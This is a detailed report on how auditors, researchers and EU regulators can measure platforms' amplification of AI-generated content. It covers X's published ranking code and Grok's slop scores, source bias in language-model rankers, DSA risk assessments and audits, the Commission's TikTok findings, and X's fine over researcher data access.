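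Auditors who want to apply the correction need sensitivity and specificity for each feed separately. Uploading known AI images, as Indicator did, measures sensitivity for the tools used, but measuring specificity would also require uploading real photographs and videos. Test uploads also don't reproduce the mix of posts in an actual feed. Auditors could instead take a large random sample from each feed and have people judge every post without seeing its label, although Rijsbosch and colleagues' trained coders often disagreed. If 30 of 100 AI-generated posts from a feed have labels, the margin of error on sensitivity is about 9 percentage points either way, too wide to tell 30% from 45% with confidence. Reducing it to about 3 points would require 1,000 AI-generated posts, and in a feed that is 20% AI-generated, coders would have to judge 5,000 posts to find them.

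## X's published ranking code and the Grok model inside it

X was the first very large platform to publish its ranking code in detail. It released part of the code in March 2023, when it was still called Twitter, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company. Musk said any interested person would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users." In a large update released in September 2025, X's language model, Grok, can give each post a "slop" score. Public code might therefore show whether a platform's software is designed to treat low-effort AI content differently, which counts and labels can't show.

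In November 2026, Bekavac and Mayer of the University of St. Gallen published an audit of the September 2025 code. They found that the code shows which mechanisms exist but rarely shows how strongly they act or whether X is using them.

### How the audit worked

The repository has about 615,000 lines of code spread over dozens of services. Reading it all in order would take too long and would still miss the weights, thresholds and prompts, which X didn't include. Bekavac and Mayer therefore worked backwards from individual features. They listed features that X's help pages and staff posts described as live or new, such as Grok, and used these statements only to decide where to look. They then started at the code that assembles the timeline and traced each feature back to the software and data that supply it, until they could fully explain it or reached something X hadn't published. They used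 the AI model Claude to help search the files and checked each claim against the code themselves.

The researchers also checked that the current For You feed uses each component, because X leaves old code in place. The 2025 release still includes three pipelines from 2023 that no longer do anything. The old files refer to 36 settings that the release doesn't define, including 17 engagement weights and filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. Without this check, they would have reported mechanisms that the released feed no longer uses.

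They sorted the remaining components into four classes.

| Class | What an outsider can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I, fully inspectable | The rule and its values | Posts older than 48 hours drop out |
| II, parameter-dependent | The rule, but not the values X uses | The multiplier for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow |
| III, interface only | That the system asks an outside model or service for something, and what kind of answer it gets | Grok's annotations |
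| IV, opaque | Only a name | The internal list of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into feeds |

### One reply's path through the code

As an example, Bekavac and Mayer trace how X decides whether to show a user a reply from a paying subscriber with a blue checkmark whom the user doesn't follow.

The reply first has to get onto a shortlist of about 1,700 posts. One component merges about 35 sources of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. Settings outside the code determine which sources run (Class II), and some sources query indexes that X hasn't published (Class III). The reply must then be less than 48 hours old, and the viewer must not have seen it. These rules are entirely visible (Class I).

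Next, the system attaches information from outside services (Class III) to the reply, including the author's subscription status, a score for how well the post matches the viewer's interests and, if the Grok layer is on, Grok's annotations.

An unpublished model called Navi then predicts how likely the viewer is to engage with the reply in each of 15 ways. The weighted sum of these predictions is the reply's base score. The system then multiplies this score by two factors, one because the viewer doesn't follow the author and one because the post is a reply. Both factors are 0.75 by default, so the reply keeps about 56% of its base score. X can change either number without changing the public code.

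Four filters, if turned on, then remove posts that Grok has marked as gore, adult content, spam or violence. Finally, the system mixes the remaining posts with advertisements, suggested accounts and about twenty other modules. The release omits the code for the product that supplies the feed's video carousel, so it would be little help to anyone studying AI-generated video there.

### Thirteen dead ends and thirty zeros

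The audit lists 13 dead ends, where code that runs depends on something missing from the release. The missing parts include both ranking models, the software that produces Grok's annotations, the definitions of Grok's labels and the switches that turn the Grok layer on or off.

All 30 ranking weights are set to 0.0 in the code. If X used those values, every post would score zero, so they must be placeholders that X replaces when the system runs. For 22 of the weights, the code allows any value from −10,000 to 10,000, so an outsider can't tell from the code whether the actions those weights apply to raise or lower a post's score.

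Comparing versions reveals more than reading one. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for those who didn't. The 2025 code has dropped these boosts but still passes subscription status to the ranking model, which may have learned to raise or lower scores because of it. Anyone who posts AI slop in bulk can buy a subscription, so this could matter for its reach. (The European Commission's 2025 fine against X was partly about the checkmark, but not about its role in ranking.)

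Some secrecy is reasonable, because X has trade secrets to protect and spammers could use published thresholds to avoid its filters. But outsiders cannot judge which of the 13 omissions those reasons justify.

### What the code shows about the slop score

Grok can attach 13 annotations to each post. Seven concern safety and quality: flags for gore, adult content, spam, violence and low quality, the slop score, and a combined record that the filters use. The other six describe the content and include tags, a main topic, an unexplained "sunny" score and the post's political leaning.

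When the Grok layer is on, the system reads these annotations from a store and attaches them to every post it ranks. They can then affect a post's reach through the four filters, the ranking model's input, or one of the multipliers that adjust the score afterwards. All of this is off by default in the published code, but X may have turned it on in production.

None of the four published filters removes posts for slop or low quality, so the slop score could affect reach only through the ranking model or the multiplier. Bekavac and Mayer say both use the annotations, but they discuss the annotations only as a group and don't specify which one drives the multiplier. Even if the ranking model does receive the slop score, it learns from what people do, so it could lower the scores of sloppy posts if people skip them or raise them if people keep watching. The audit therefore doesn't show whether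 the slop score reduces a post's reach, increases it or has no effect.

The release is clearer about the political label, which a code comment describes as "used only for metrics tracking". No published filter, multiplier or model input uses it. The system can log how many left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts it served to each viewer, although this logging is also off by default. X could calculate how much it amplifies posts with high slop scores by keeping the same counts for them in both the ranked and chronological feeds.

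Such a figure would still depend on what Grok labels as slop, and the release never defines the term. The name alone is weak evidence of what the score measures. Bekavac and Mayer note, for example, that the "safety blocklist" of Meta's AI agent Muse includes the websites of the *New York Times* and the BBC. Grok might give a high slop score to a dull post that a person wrote and a low one to a polished AI-generated video. Before using the scores to measure AI content, an auditor would have to test them on posts whose origin is known.

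### Why the labels would still not be reproducible

If X published the prompts and trained weights of the Grok model that annotates posts, the annotations would move from Class III to Class II in Bekavac and Mayer's classification, because outsiders could see how X instructs the model. But they still couldn't reproduce the labels. A conventional classifier with fixed weights gives a post the same score every time, whereas a language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently on a second try. X runs Grok once per post and stores the answer for the feed to use.

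Suppose X has stored a slop label for each of 1,000 borderline posts, and Grok would call each one slop 60% of the time. An auditor who ran the same model once on each post would get a different answer for about 400 of them, even if X had followed its published method exactly.

Repeated runs of Grok would agree much more often with the randomness turned off and the same model version, settings and inputs. The auditor would need to know which version, settings and inputs X used on the day it labeled the post, including any images or earlier replies that Grok saw. It would be simpler for X to hand over the stored labels, since a study of amplification needs the labels the system acted on. Running Grok several times on a sample of posts would then show how reliable those labels are.

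### The rewritten code of 2026

X published a separate, rewritten version of its ranking code in January 2026. Bekavac and Mayer didn't analyze it because they had already begun their analysis and X's help pages still referred to the older repository. Their findings may therefore describe software X has since replaced.

Musk promised monthly releases with notes for developers, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The documentation states that X removed every hand-written ranking feature. xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026) explains that a transformer (the type of neural network behind modern language models) now ranks everything, using code ported from Grok-1, an early version of Grok. Wiedemann argues in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that the result is less transparent than it looks, because any preferences are now inside the trained model instead of in readable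 code. This is a fair warning, though the 2025 system also relied on a ranking model that outsiders could not inspect.

X's rewritten code still includes a slop score. Software developer Aras, who read the repository for *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, found it among the outputs of Grox, the component that uses Grok to analyze posts. Grox also returns a quality score, a description, tags and topics. The prompt was missing, and the code didn't show what X ultimately does with the score. The part that assembles the feed wouldn't compile because another module, which the code refers to 18 times in 16 files, was missing.

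In August 2026, X made its public code 10 to 15 times larger and included the ranking weights and filters, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said outsiders could run some systems themselves, such as the ranker. But *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the release, lists Grox's prompts and the ranking model's live weights among the things X left out. Some of the filters' severity cutoffs are set to 9.99, which the guide takes to be a placeholder. SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, does publish the prompts for its chat assistant in a public repository.

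The weights partly solve the problem of the 30 zeros. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, reports that in the early December release a predicted like adds 0.708 points to a post's score and a predicted "not interested" subtracts 55.72. A 30% chance of a like therefore adds about 0.21 points, and a 0.4% chance of "not interested" is enough to cancel that. This could hold back slop that irritates even a few people. But the trained model produces the percentages, so an outsider who knows the weights still can't calculate a real post's score. The weights also change often. In Mick's figures, the penalty for "not interested" was 43.2 points in August and had been raised four times by December.

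Mick also describes a label called "llm slop", which X's automatic checks put on AI-written replies for 30 days. Replies by large accounts are exempt, and so are some answers within a conversation. The label follows a July campaign against AI-generated spam. *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* (Montti, 2026) reports that X posted live updates on the campaign for 24 hours. The label is the closest thing in the public code to a rule about machine-written text, and it appears intended to suppress such text. It covers replies, so it reveals little about AI-generated images and videos in the For You feed. Mick reads each release with Claude's help, so this is one user's interpretation, not a systematic audit.

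X has also added labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to its documentation, a post with one of these labels earns no points for the action it fishes for. Mick couldn't confirm that the penalty was live, because the public code doesn't include the final switch that turns it on.

Slashdot reports that X now also lets users who posted at least ten times in the past month download a file showing whether X has labeled their account or posts. Researchers could ask volunteers to share these files and see who receives which labels. But the files would not let them compare the labels with what appears in feeds, and the sample would miss spammers, who have little reason to volunteer.

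### Does the published code match what X runs?

Musk promised on 15 July 2026 to release X's whole codebase after a security review and to invite third parties to check that it matches what X runs, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). The check would have to cover the live settings and trained models as well as the code, because the settings and models decide most of what users see.

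Outsiders can run a weaker test by checking feeds against the published rules. If the main ranking pipeline drops every post older than 48 hours, for example, a volunteer's feed shouldn't contain a ranked post that is four days old. Such a post would suggest that X runs different code, or that the post came through another channel, such as the video carousel. A feed with no violations would be only weak evidence that X runs the published code, since many different systems would also pass.

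The published code may also be out of date. In 2023 Musk said that X would update its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but the older repository received only two substantial updates in its first two and a half years. Bekavac and Mayer want X to give its releases version numbers that match the live system, so that auditors can tell which version was running when they collected their data.

Even incomplete code lets researchers run experiments they couldn't run on a live platform. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 algorithm and simulated how posts from the 2024 US election would spread under different scoring rules. Changing the weights did little to reduce the advantage of low-credibility sources, and sometimes increased it. The advantage did shrink when the system boosted a post only if it had enough predicted replies or quotes.

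The score in X's 2023 ranking formula is a sum, so many quick likes can make up for a lack of replies. Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of the engagement on those from low-credibility sources and 46% on those from credible ones. AI slop that people like without discussing could benefit in the same way. But the simulation shows only how the 2023 formula would behave with simulated users.

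### Do language models prefer machine-written text?

The European Commission has opened an inquiry into the risks of Grok. Other platforms may follow X in using language models to rank posts. Mark Zuckerberg said on Meta's earnings call for the last quarter of 2025 that the company was "working on merging LLMs with the recommendation systems" behind Facebook, Instagram and Threads. As language models do more of the ranking, they could favor machine-written text even if no rule in the code requires it.

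Researchers call this source bias and have found it mostly in neural retrievers, which search engines use to match documents to a query by meaning. The usual test gives a retriever two passages with the same content, one by a person and one by a language model, and records which it ranks higher. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) describes Cocktail, a benchmark that adds machine-written counterparts to a standard set of search tests to allow this comparison across many topics. Other teams have reported similar preferences in recommendation, searches that combine text with images, and systems that look up documents before answering a question.

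There are several competing explanations. One is that retrievers and text generators have similar architectures. Another involves perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

where N is the number of words and p_i is the probability that the model gave to word i before seeing it. If the model gives every word a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20, and if it gives every word 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. Machine-written text tends to be more predictable and so to have lower perplexity, and some evidence suggests that retrievers prefer such text. *Relevance Supervision* proposes a third cause. The examples that teach a retriever which passages are relevant also teach it to treat surface features of the text as signs of relevance, and machine-written text often has those features.

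Automated ranking does not inevitably favor machine-written text. Older search methods, which match the words in a query with those in a document, vary in whether they rank human-written or machine-written text higher, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025).

If the transformer architecture causes the bias, any feed that relies on a transformer could have it, but if the training examples cause it, the outcome depends on what the platform trains on. X's ranker learns from likes, replies and other engagement instead of judgments of relevance, so the findings about search may not apply to it. It could still learn to favor AI-assisted posts if people respond to them more, as they did in the LinkedIn study described earlier, but the cause would then be users' behavior and not a bias in the model toward machine-written text.

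Grok's annotations differ because a language model reads each post and judges its quality. If Grok rated machine-written prose as clearer than human prose, it might give it better quality scores and lower slop scores. The public code can't show whether Grok does this. Studies of retrievers don't settle the question either, because retrievers match documents to queries rather than judge their quality.

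Even a slight preference for AI-generated posts could have a visible effect, because a feed shows only a tiny part of the posts the system considers. Suppose that 20% of the 1,700 posts on a shortlist are AI-generated, and that the ranker scores them a tenth of a standard deviation higher than equally engaging human posts. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve and the feed shows the top 1%, AI-generated posts would fill just under 25% of it, an amplification of about 23% over their share of the shortlist.

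No study appears to have demonstrated source bias in a platform's live feed. X could test for it by having a model rewrite several thousand human posts and comparing its live ranker's scores for both versions, without showing the rewrites to anyone. It could also compare Grok's slop and quality scores for each pair. Outsiders can run the published ranker, but without the live weights they would be testing a different model. They could instead post matched versions from similar accounts and count the views, but people's first reactions would soon influence the ranking, making it hard to separate the ranker's bias from the audience's preferences.

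## Risk reports, paid auditors and Commission investigations under the Digital Services Act

X left Grok's prompts and its live ranking model out of its public code, but under the DSA it can't keep them from the auditors it pays or from European Commission officials who ask to see them. X and the other very large platforms must also publish an annual report on the risks their services create. So far, these duties don't appear to have produced a public figure for how much any platform amplifies AI-generated content.

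### The yearly cycle

Article 34 requires each very large platform to assess risks from illegal content and risks to elections, minors, fundamental rights, public security, public health and people's well-being, according to Peers. The company must do this every year, and again before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. Under Article 35, it must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks.

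Under Article 34, platforms have to consider AI-generated content only where it could contribute to a risk, such as AI videos of fake doctors that could harm public health or deepfakes of candidates that could affect an election. A platform could leave out most slop, such as the cartoon of a cat driving a bus, on the grounds that it harms nobody. It could therefore argue that it had met its duties without working out how much of its feed is AI-generated.

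Under Article 37, the platform chooses and pays the firm that audits it each year. If the auditor recommends changes, the platform must respond in an "audit implementation report". Under Article 42, it must publish the risk assessment, its mitigation measures, the audit and the implementation report within three months of receiving the audit. Audits of the first 19 services the Commission designated, in April 2023, are due around the end of August, so most of their reports come out from late November.

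According to guidance from the European Commission, a company may remove information from the public versions if it is confidential or if publishing it would seriously weaken the service's security, undermine public security or harm users. The company must justify each cut to the regulators and should black the text out instead of silently deleting it. Information counts as confidential only if few people know it, its release could cause serious harm, and the interest in secrecy deserves protection when weighed against the public's interest. A platform would probably struggle to show that a single figure, such as the AI-generated share of its views, met all three conditions, but it doesn't have to include that figure in the report at all.

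A company must publish its latest risk assessment even if its auditor hasn't yet covered the same period, so readers may wait another year for an outside check.

The European Board for Digital Services (2026), made up of the national regulators, also drew on these reports for its second yearly report on the most prominent and recurrent risks, published on 1 July.

### What a paid auditor can ask for

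*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the rules for these audits and gives auditors far more access than any outside researcher has. Before the audit starts, the company must hand over a description of its internal controls, the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, and all related measurements, past and present. It must then give the auditor any data the auditor needs, including personal data, and access to its IT systems, test environments, staff and offices. If TikTok measures how its feed treats AI videos as part of checking its compliance, its auditor is entitled to the results.

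The company may not influence the auditor's methods. It must also check that the auditor hasn't sold it related services, such as advice on complying with the DSA. These rules reduce the conflict of interest but can't remove it, because the company still chooses its next auditor.

Auditors must reach a "reasonable level of assurance", meaning high but not absolute confidence based on sufficient evidence. For each duty, they conclude "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor who can't reach a conclusion with that confidence must explain why.

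Auditors judge compliance against the company's own benchmarks. If the company meets its benchmarks but the auditor has comments on them, the conclusion is "positive with comments", which still means that the company complied. For example, a platform whose benchmark is to label every video that arrives with Content Credentials could pass even if most AI videos arrived without them and went unlabeled.

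Auditors must test an algorithm if they have reasonable doubts about what the company has told them. Otherwise they can decide whether a test is necessary. The regulation's recitals, which explain the rules but aren't binding, recommend testing algorithmic systems in general, including by scraping the live platform, and mention recommender systems that use large language models. An auditor could therefore run the kind of sock-puppet experiment that academics have run on TikTok and X, and check the results against the company's logs.

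The audit produces an opinion on compliance and does not measure harm. Auditors must judge whether mitigation measures are effective, partly by comparing how the company handled a risk before and after introducing them. But a company can handle a risk better while the problem grows. For example, if a platform goes from labeling 30% of 100 AI videos to 50% of 300, the number of unlabeled AI videos rises from 70 to 150. Scott and Jahangir warn that the published documents don't address whether companies are keeping users safe.

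### How the first auditors checked algorithms

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares how auditors checked three duties that depend on algorithms. It uses four reports from the first round of audits, about 180 pages in all, covering August 2023 to June 2024. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok.

| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
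|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how recommendations work | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Checked that the options were available and easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence that the options worked throughout the period |
| Show minors no ads based on profiling | Reported checking that YouTube sorts minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no method or figure | Accepted the age that users state | Gave no opinion on the broader duty to protect minors, because the Commission had an open case |
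| Don't target ads using sensitive data, such as health or political opinions | Checked that advertisers can't select such categories | Relied on a contract that makes the data controller responsible | Tested that the system blocks ads containing forbidden keywords |

EY's check of YouTube's recommendations was better than its check of Meta's, because it tested whether the option changed the recommendations, while the Meta check looked for a button. But EY didn't report how large the change was, so an option that changed one recommendation in a thousand might have passed. Audit methods varied within EY as well as between firms. EY's reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical, although the two platforms have different users.

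Solarova and colleagues found that TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted it couldn't verify something, while YouTube and Meta received positive ones despite similar difficulties. They suggest that the results may reflect the auditors' methods more than the platforms' conduct. Two firms and three companies are too few to tell, but the methods in the table differ enough to make this plausible. If so, companies have a reason to prefer auditors who are less open about what they couldn't check.

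An open Commission case can leave a gap in the yearly audit, as KPMG's missing opinion shows. The Commission is now investigating the recommender systems of TikTok and X, so the audits could provide the least information about the feeds that most concern regulators.

The auditors' tests may have been more thorough than they appear, because Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the reports, not the confidential annexes. The auditors followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking whether an organization's controls exist and work as documented. These audits cover duties that no experiment on a feed could assess, such as security and governance, and the researchers agree that the audits remain essential. They also accept that rigid common standards might not suit every platform.

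Auditors sometimes find against the company that pays them. In 2026, FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, according to Scott and Jahangir. Pornhub had again refused to check every visitor's age, arguing that checks would push people to less safe sites and risk adults' privacy. An open refusal like this is much easier for an auditor to judge than the behavior of a ranking model.

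The three duties in *Beyond the Checkbox* don't include risk assessment or mitigation, which matter most for amplification. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law examined the platforms' risk assessments from 2023 to 2025 for EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026). It found five major gaps and concluded that the assessments in their current form were unlikely to provide meaningful transparency or accountability.

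### The case for simulated users

Solarova and colleagues want auditors to add tests with simulated users. Checking a recommender on a single day isn't enough because, unlike a company's financial records, it keeps learning from new data. Automated accounts could track what it does over weeks, so auditors wouldn't have to rely only on the company's documents. The company's explanations can also be unreliable. The researchers cite a study in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented.

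For example, an auditor could set up accounts aged 14 to 17 and others aged 18 to 25, with the same mix of interests. Each account would use the platform for up to an hour a day for 20 days, and the auditor would count the ads that match its interests. If the minors' accounts weren't shown significantly fewer of these ads than the adults' accounts, the auditor would conclude that the platform was profiling minors.

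That rule needs changing, because "not significantly fewer" can mean only that the sample was small. If 10 of 50 ads shown to minors match their interests, compared with 15 of 50 for adults, the gap could easily be chance, so the auditor would report a violation. With 200 of 1,000 and 300 of 1,000, the percentages are the same but the gap is clearly significant, so the auditor would report none. A better test would compare minors who watch gaming videos with minors who watch beauty videos. The law bans ads based on profiling for minors altogether, so both groups should see much the same ads, unless the platform matches ads to the video playing at the time.

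The same approach could test controls on AI-generated content. An auditor could run two sets of accounts that behave identically, ask TikTok to show less AI-generated content to one set, and have people count the AI videos in both feeds, including unlabeled ones.

Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that such audits are technically demanding, that scripted accounts don't behave like real people, and that earlier audits have been hard to replicate. One team member, Branislav Pecher, also led the 64-account TikTok audit described earlier, so the team has a professional interest in the method. Still, the auditing rules already allow these tests. An auditor with access to a company's test environments could avoid some of the obstacles that outsiders face, such as bot detection.

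### What the 2026 reports say about generative AI

Scott and Jahangir searched the 2026 reports as companies published them. Most companies had rated AI as an emerging threat in 2025, but in 2026 they discussed generative AI in connection with nearly every kind of harm.

Google added the risks of people turning to AI when thinking about suicide or self-harm and of unhealthy relationships with chatbots. X acknowledged that AI features can make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce, but it mostly described this as a risk from content made elsewhere. TikTok said that AI had made illegal content easier to create and gave the number of videos it had labeled. The Chinese marketplace AliExpress said that generative AI had made fake reviews harder to tell from real ones.

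These statements cover what people make with AI and how they use it, but none shows how many views AI-generated content received, what share of any feed it made up, or how platforms rank it. TikTok's total comes closest, but it counts labeled videos, not views. The companies evidently either don't consider these figures a necessary part of a risk assessment or don't want to publish them.

This account of the 2026 reports is provisional. Some hadn't been published by 1 December, and the search tool Scott and Jahangir built finds only exact words, so it could miss a passage on ranking that uses different terms.

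Readers also have few ways to check what the companies do say. Zornetta (2026) notes that people call for verification because they think transparency reports can guide policy only if somebody can reliably check them. Court cases offer one source of comparison, and KGI's *Measuring Risk* (2026) sets Meta's and TikTok's EU risk assessments beside US litigation against the two companies.

### What the Commission can demand

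Under Article 40(1), the Commission can require platforms to provide the data it needs to monitor compliance, so it doesn't have to rely on their reports or the auditors they choose. According to *DSA Recital 96*, this can include data on the accuracy, functioning and testing of recommender systems. Article 40(3) obliges platforms to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their algorithms on request. The regulator in the EU country where a platform is established can also use both powers.

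Article 72 lets the Commission order access to a platform's databases and algorithms. The Commission can bring in outside auditors and experts, and under Article 69 it can enter the company's premises and examine documents, according to the commentary *Requests for access restrictions and cooperation with national courts*. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that doesn't comply.

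Unlike any outsider, the Commission could therefore order X to report, for example, what share of its For You and Following feeds consists of posts with high slop scores, and to hand over the Grok prompt used to produce those scores.

But the Commission can use these powers only to supervise compliance with the DSA, so it would need to connect the request to a duty, such as X's duty to assess how its recommender affects elections or health. It also doesn't have to publish what it receives, so regulators could know how much a platform amplifies AI-generated content years before the public does.

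Investigations usually move from requests for information to formal proceedings, a preliminary finding and a final decision. In the final decision, the Commission can fine the company and order it to change its practices. Peers notes that a company can avoid a fine by agreeing to binding commitments before that decision.

### TikTok's "rabbit holes"

The Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024, according to Schjødt's *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny*. It issued preliminary findings on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay in February 2026, on minors' accounts in July, and on the For You feed itself on 6 November (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*).

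The Commission alleges that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it TikTok recommends, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. It argues that TikTok neither assessed this risk properly nor did enough to reduce it. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as those in the "what I eat in a day" trend, because the alleged harm comes from repetition.

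TikTok's own 2025 risk report has a section on "Concentrated Content", its term for repeated exposure to similar material, as Isola (2026) notes in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* But TikTok gave a single set of ratings to the whole category of "Online Engagement Risks", which also includes extended use and comparing oneself with others. It rated the category's severity as medium-high, its probability as likely, and the risk remaining after its safeguards as medium. Outsiders cannot tell from these ratings how likely TikTok thinks rabbit holes are, or for whom.

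TikTok's main safeguard is "dispersion", which is meant to stop the feed from recommending a series of similar videos on certain themes. TikTok doesn't say how much repetition it allows. To support its medium rating, it cited figures on videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola objects that dispersion deals with videos that don't break the rules, so removals can't show whether it works. If a teenager's feed contained 300 videos about sadness in a week and three broke the rules, removing those three would leave 297. Isola also criticizes TikTok for measuring its user tools by how many people adopted them rather than by their effect.

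Commission officials told reporters they had tested these safeguards and found that dispersion is ineffective, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. They had obtained internal documents and data from TikTok and analyzed around 20,000 videos with psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. One official said the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm."

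That remark supports auditing with simulated users, since it suggests that regulators can build a case from a platform's outputs. But the Commission also had internal documents, which academics lack. Outsiders can't yet judge whether its tests were sound, because it keeps its methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them. TikTok can examine and contest the evidence, and it rejects the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). The findings aren't final, but the Commission could fine TikTok if it confirms them.

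TikTok may already have better evidence on dispersion. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review, which described a control group of about 10% of users who didn't get design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. If TikTok chose the group at random, this was a holdout experiment like Twitter's, and its logs could show how much the changes altered people's feeds. Such experiments also pose an ethical problem. The group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide, and in August 2026 US senators demanded answers from TikTok about his death.

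The findings should affect TikTok's next audit as well. An auditor who has reasonable doubts about a company's claims must test the algorithm, and a Commission finding that dispersion does not work is a good reason for doubt. In 2024, however, KPMG responded to an open case by giving no opinion on the duty concerned.

The Commission's argument could extend to AI slop, because it doesn't depend on any single video being harmful. A feed of hundreds of nearly identical AI videos for toddlers might raise the same concern. But the Commission would need evidence that the repetition harms people, not just that the feed contains a lot of slop. It drew on psychologists and psychiatrists to make that case for sadness and body image.

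As a remedy, the Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations more on what users say they want and less on signals such as how long they watch. This might affect slop more directly, because slop that people watch to the end without having asked for it would lose some of its advantage. The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would ban platforms from relying only on engagement signals when recommending content to children. Officials say the TikTok investigation directly inspired that provision, and that they are looking at other platforms too.

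### X, Grok and ChatGPT

The Commission's 2026 inquiry into X covers both its recommender system and Grok. According to Scott and Jahangir, the concern about Grok is that it may have generated sexually explicit images of people without their consent. X remained under investigation on 1 December. Its new risk report mostly attributes the risk of such images to tools elsewhere and does little to address the concern about Grok. If adding Grok's image features was likely to have a critical impact on the risks in Article 34, X also had to assess those risks before launch.

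X is an unusually good subject for measuring amplification because the same company runs the generator and the feed. X should be able to match the images Grok made on the platform with its records of which posts people saw. The Commission could then ask X how often each feed showed those images, without needing labels, detectors or human coders to identify them. The figure would cover only Grok's output, but it would be far more exact than any outside count.

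An investigation may take years. The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok more than two and a half years before it issued preliminary findings on the For You feed.

OpenAI is only starting the yearly cycle. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, and Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act* gives the end of December as the deadline for meeting the extra duties. OpenAI's first risk assessment is due then, but the public may not see one until the end of March 2028. Under the audit rules, the first audit has to be complete by the end of December 2027, and OpenAI then has three months to publish it along with a risk assessment. The Commission encourages companies to publish their first assessment earlier but can't require it.

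ChatGPT doesn't rank a feed of users' posts as TikTok does, so its reports will probably reveal more about how people make AI-generated content than about how it spreads. But as a search engine, ChatGPT chooses which web pages to use in its answers. An auditor could use matched pairs of human-written and machine-written pages to test whether it favors machine-written text, as researchers have found neural retrievers do.

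## Public data: the fine against X

Auditors and regulators can see a platform's internal data, but the public versions of their reports and decisions leave out confidential information. Outside researchers see less. Article 40(12) of the DSA gives them a right to data that is already visible on a platform's pages. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, about €40 million of it for obstructing that right and the rest for misleading blue checkmarks and an advertising archive that was hard to search. This was the first non-compliance decision under the DSA, as Chan reported for the Associated Press in *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros*.

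### Who can ask, and for what

Article 40(12) requires very large platforms to give qualifying researchers access, "without undue delay", to data that is publicly accessible in their interface, including real-time data where technically possible. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work and be able to keep the data secure. They must also show that the data and the period of access are necessary and proportionate. They may use the data only for research that contributes to detecting, identifying and understanding systemic risks in the EU.

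Researchers don't need to belong to a university or any other organization, or live in the EU, to get access to public data. X disputed both points, and the Commission ruled against it.

The DSA doesn't define "publicly accessible". Recital 98 gives examples, such as the number of views, reactions, shares and comments on content from public pages, public groups and public figures. Platforms have decided for themselves what else counts. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) reports that Meta has changed its definition three times since it launched its research tool.

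### How X handled applications

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) describes how researchers lost free access to data when Twitter became X. Twitter opened its data to researchers in 2006, and from 2021 academics could retrieve up to 10 million tweets a month for free. X closed that program in spring 2023. Researchers halted or canceled more than a hundred documented projects between April and November.

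Article 40(12) began to apply to X on 28 August 2023. At first, X pointed researchers to its commercial API, an interface through which software can request data in bulk. The $100 monthly tier allowed 10,000 posts a month, the $5,000 tier allowed 1 million, and the next tier started at $42,000. X also said researchers could have written to a general help address for EU users, but it had never told them they could request data there.

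X launched an application form on 9 November 2023, four weeks after the Commission sent it questions about researcher access. By the end of the year, it had received 143 applications. It approved none before 26 January 2024, almost five months after its duty to give access began, and by 8 May only 12 researchers had access.

The published copy of the decision hides most of the totals, but Marsh and Seiling (2026) note in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that it still gives the acceptance rate in May 2024, 4.7%. If that rate covers all applications, X had received about 255. Fabbri (2026) reports in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* that X had rejected 95.8%. The two percentages add up to more than 100, so they must use different totals, but both indicate that X rejected nearly all applications.

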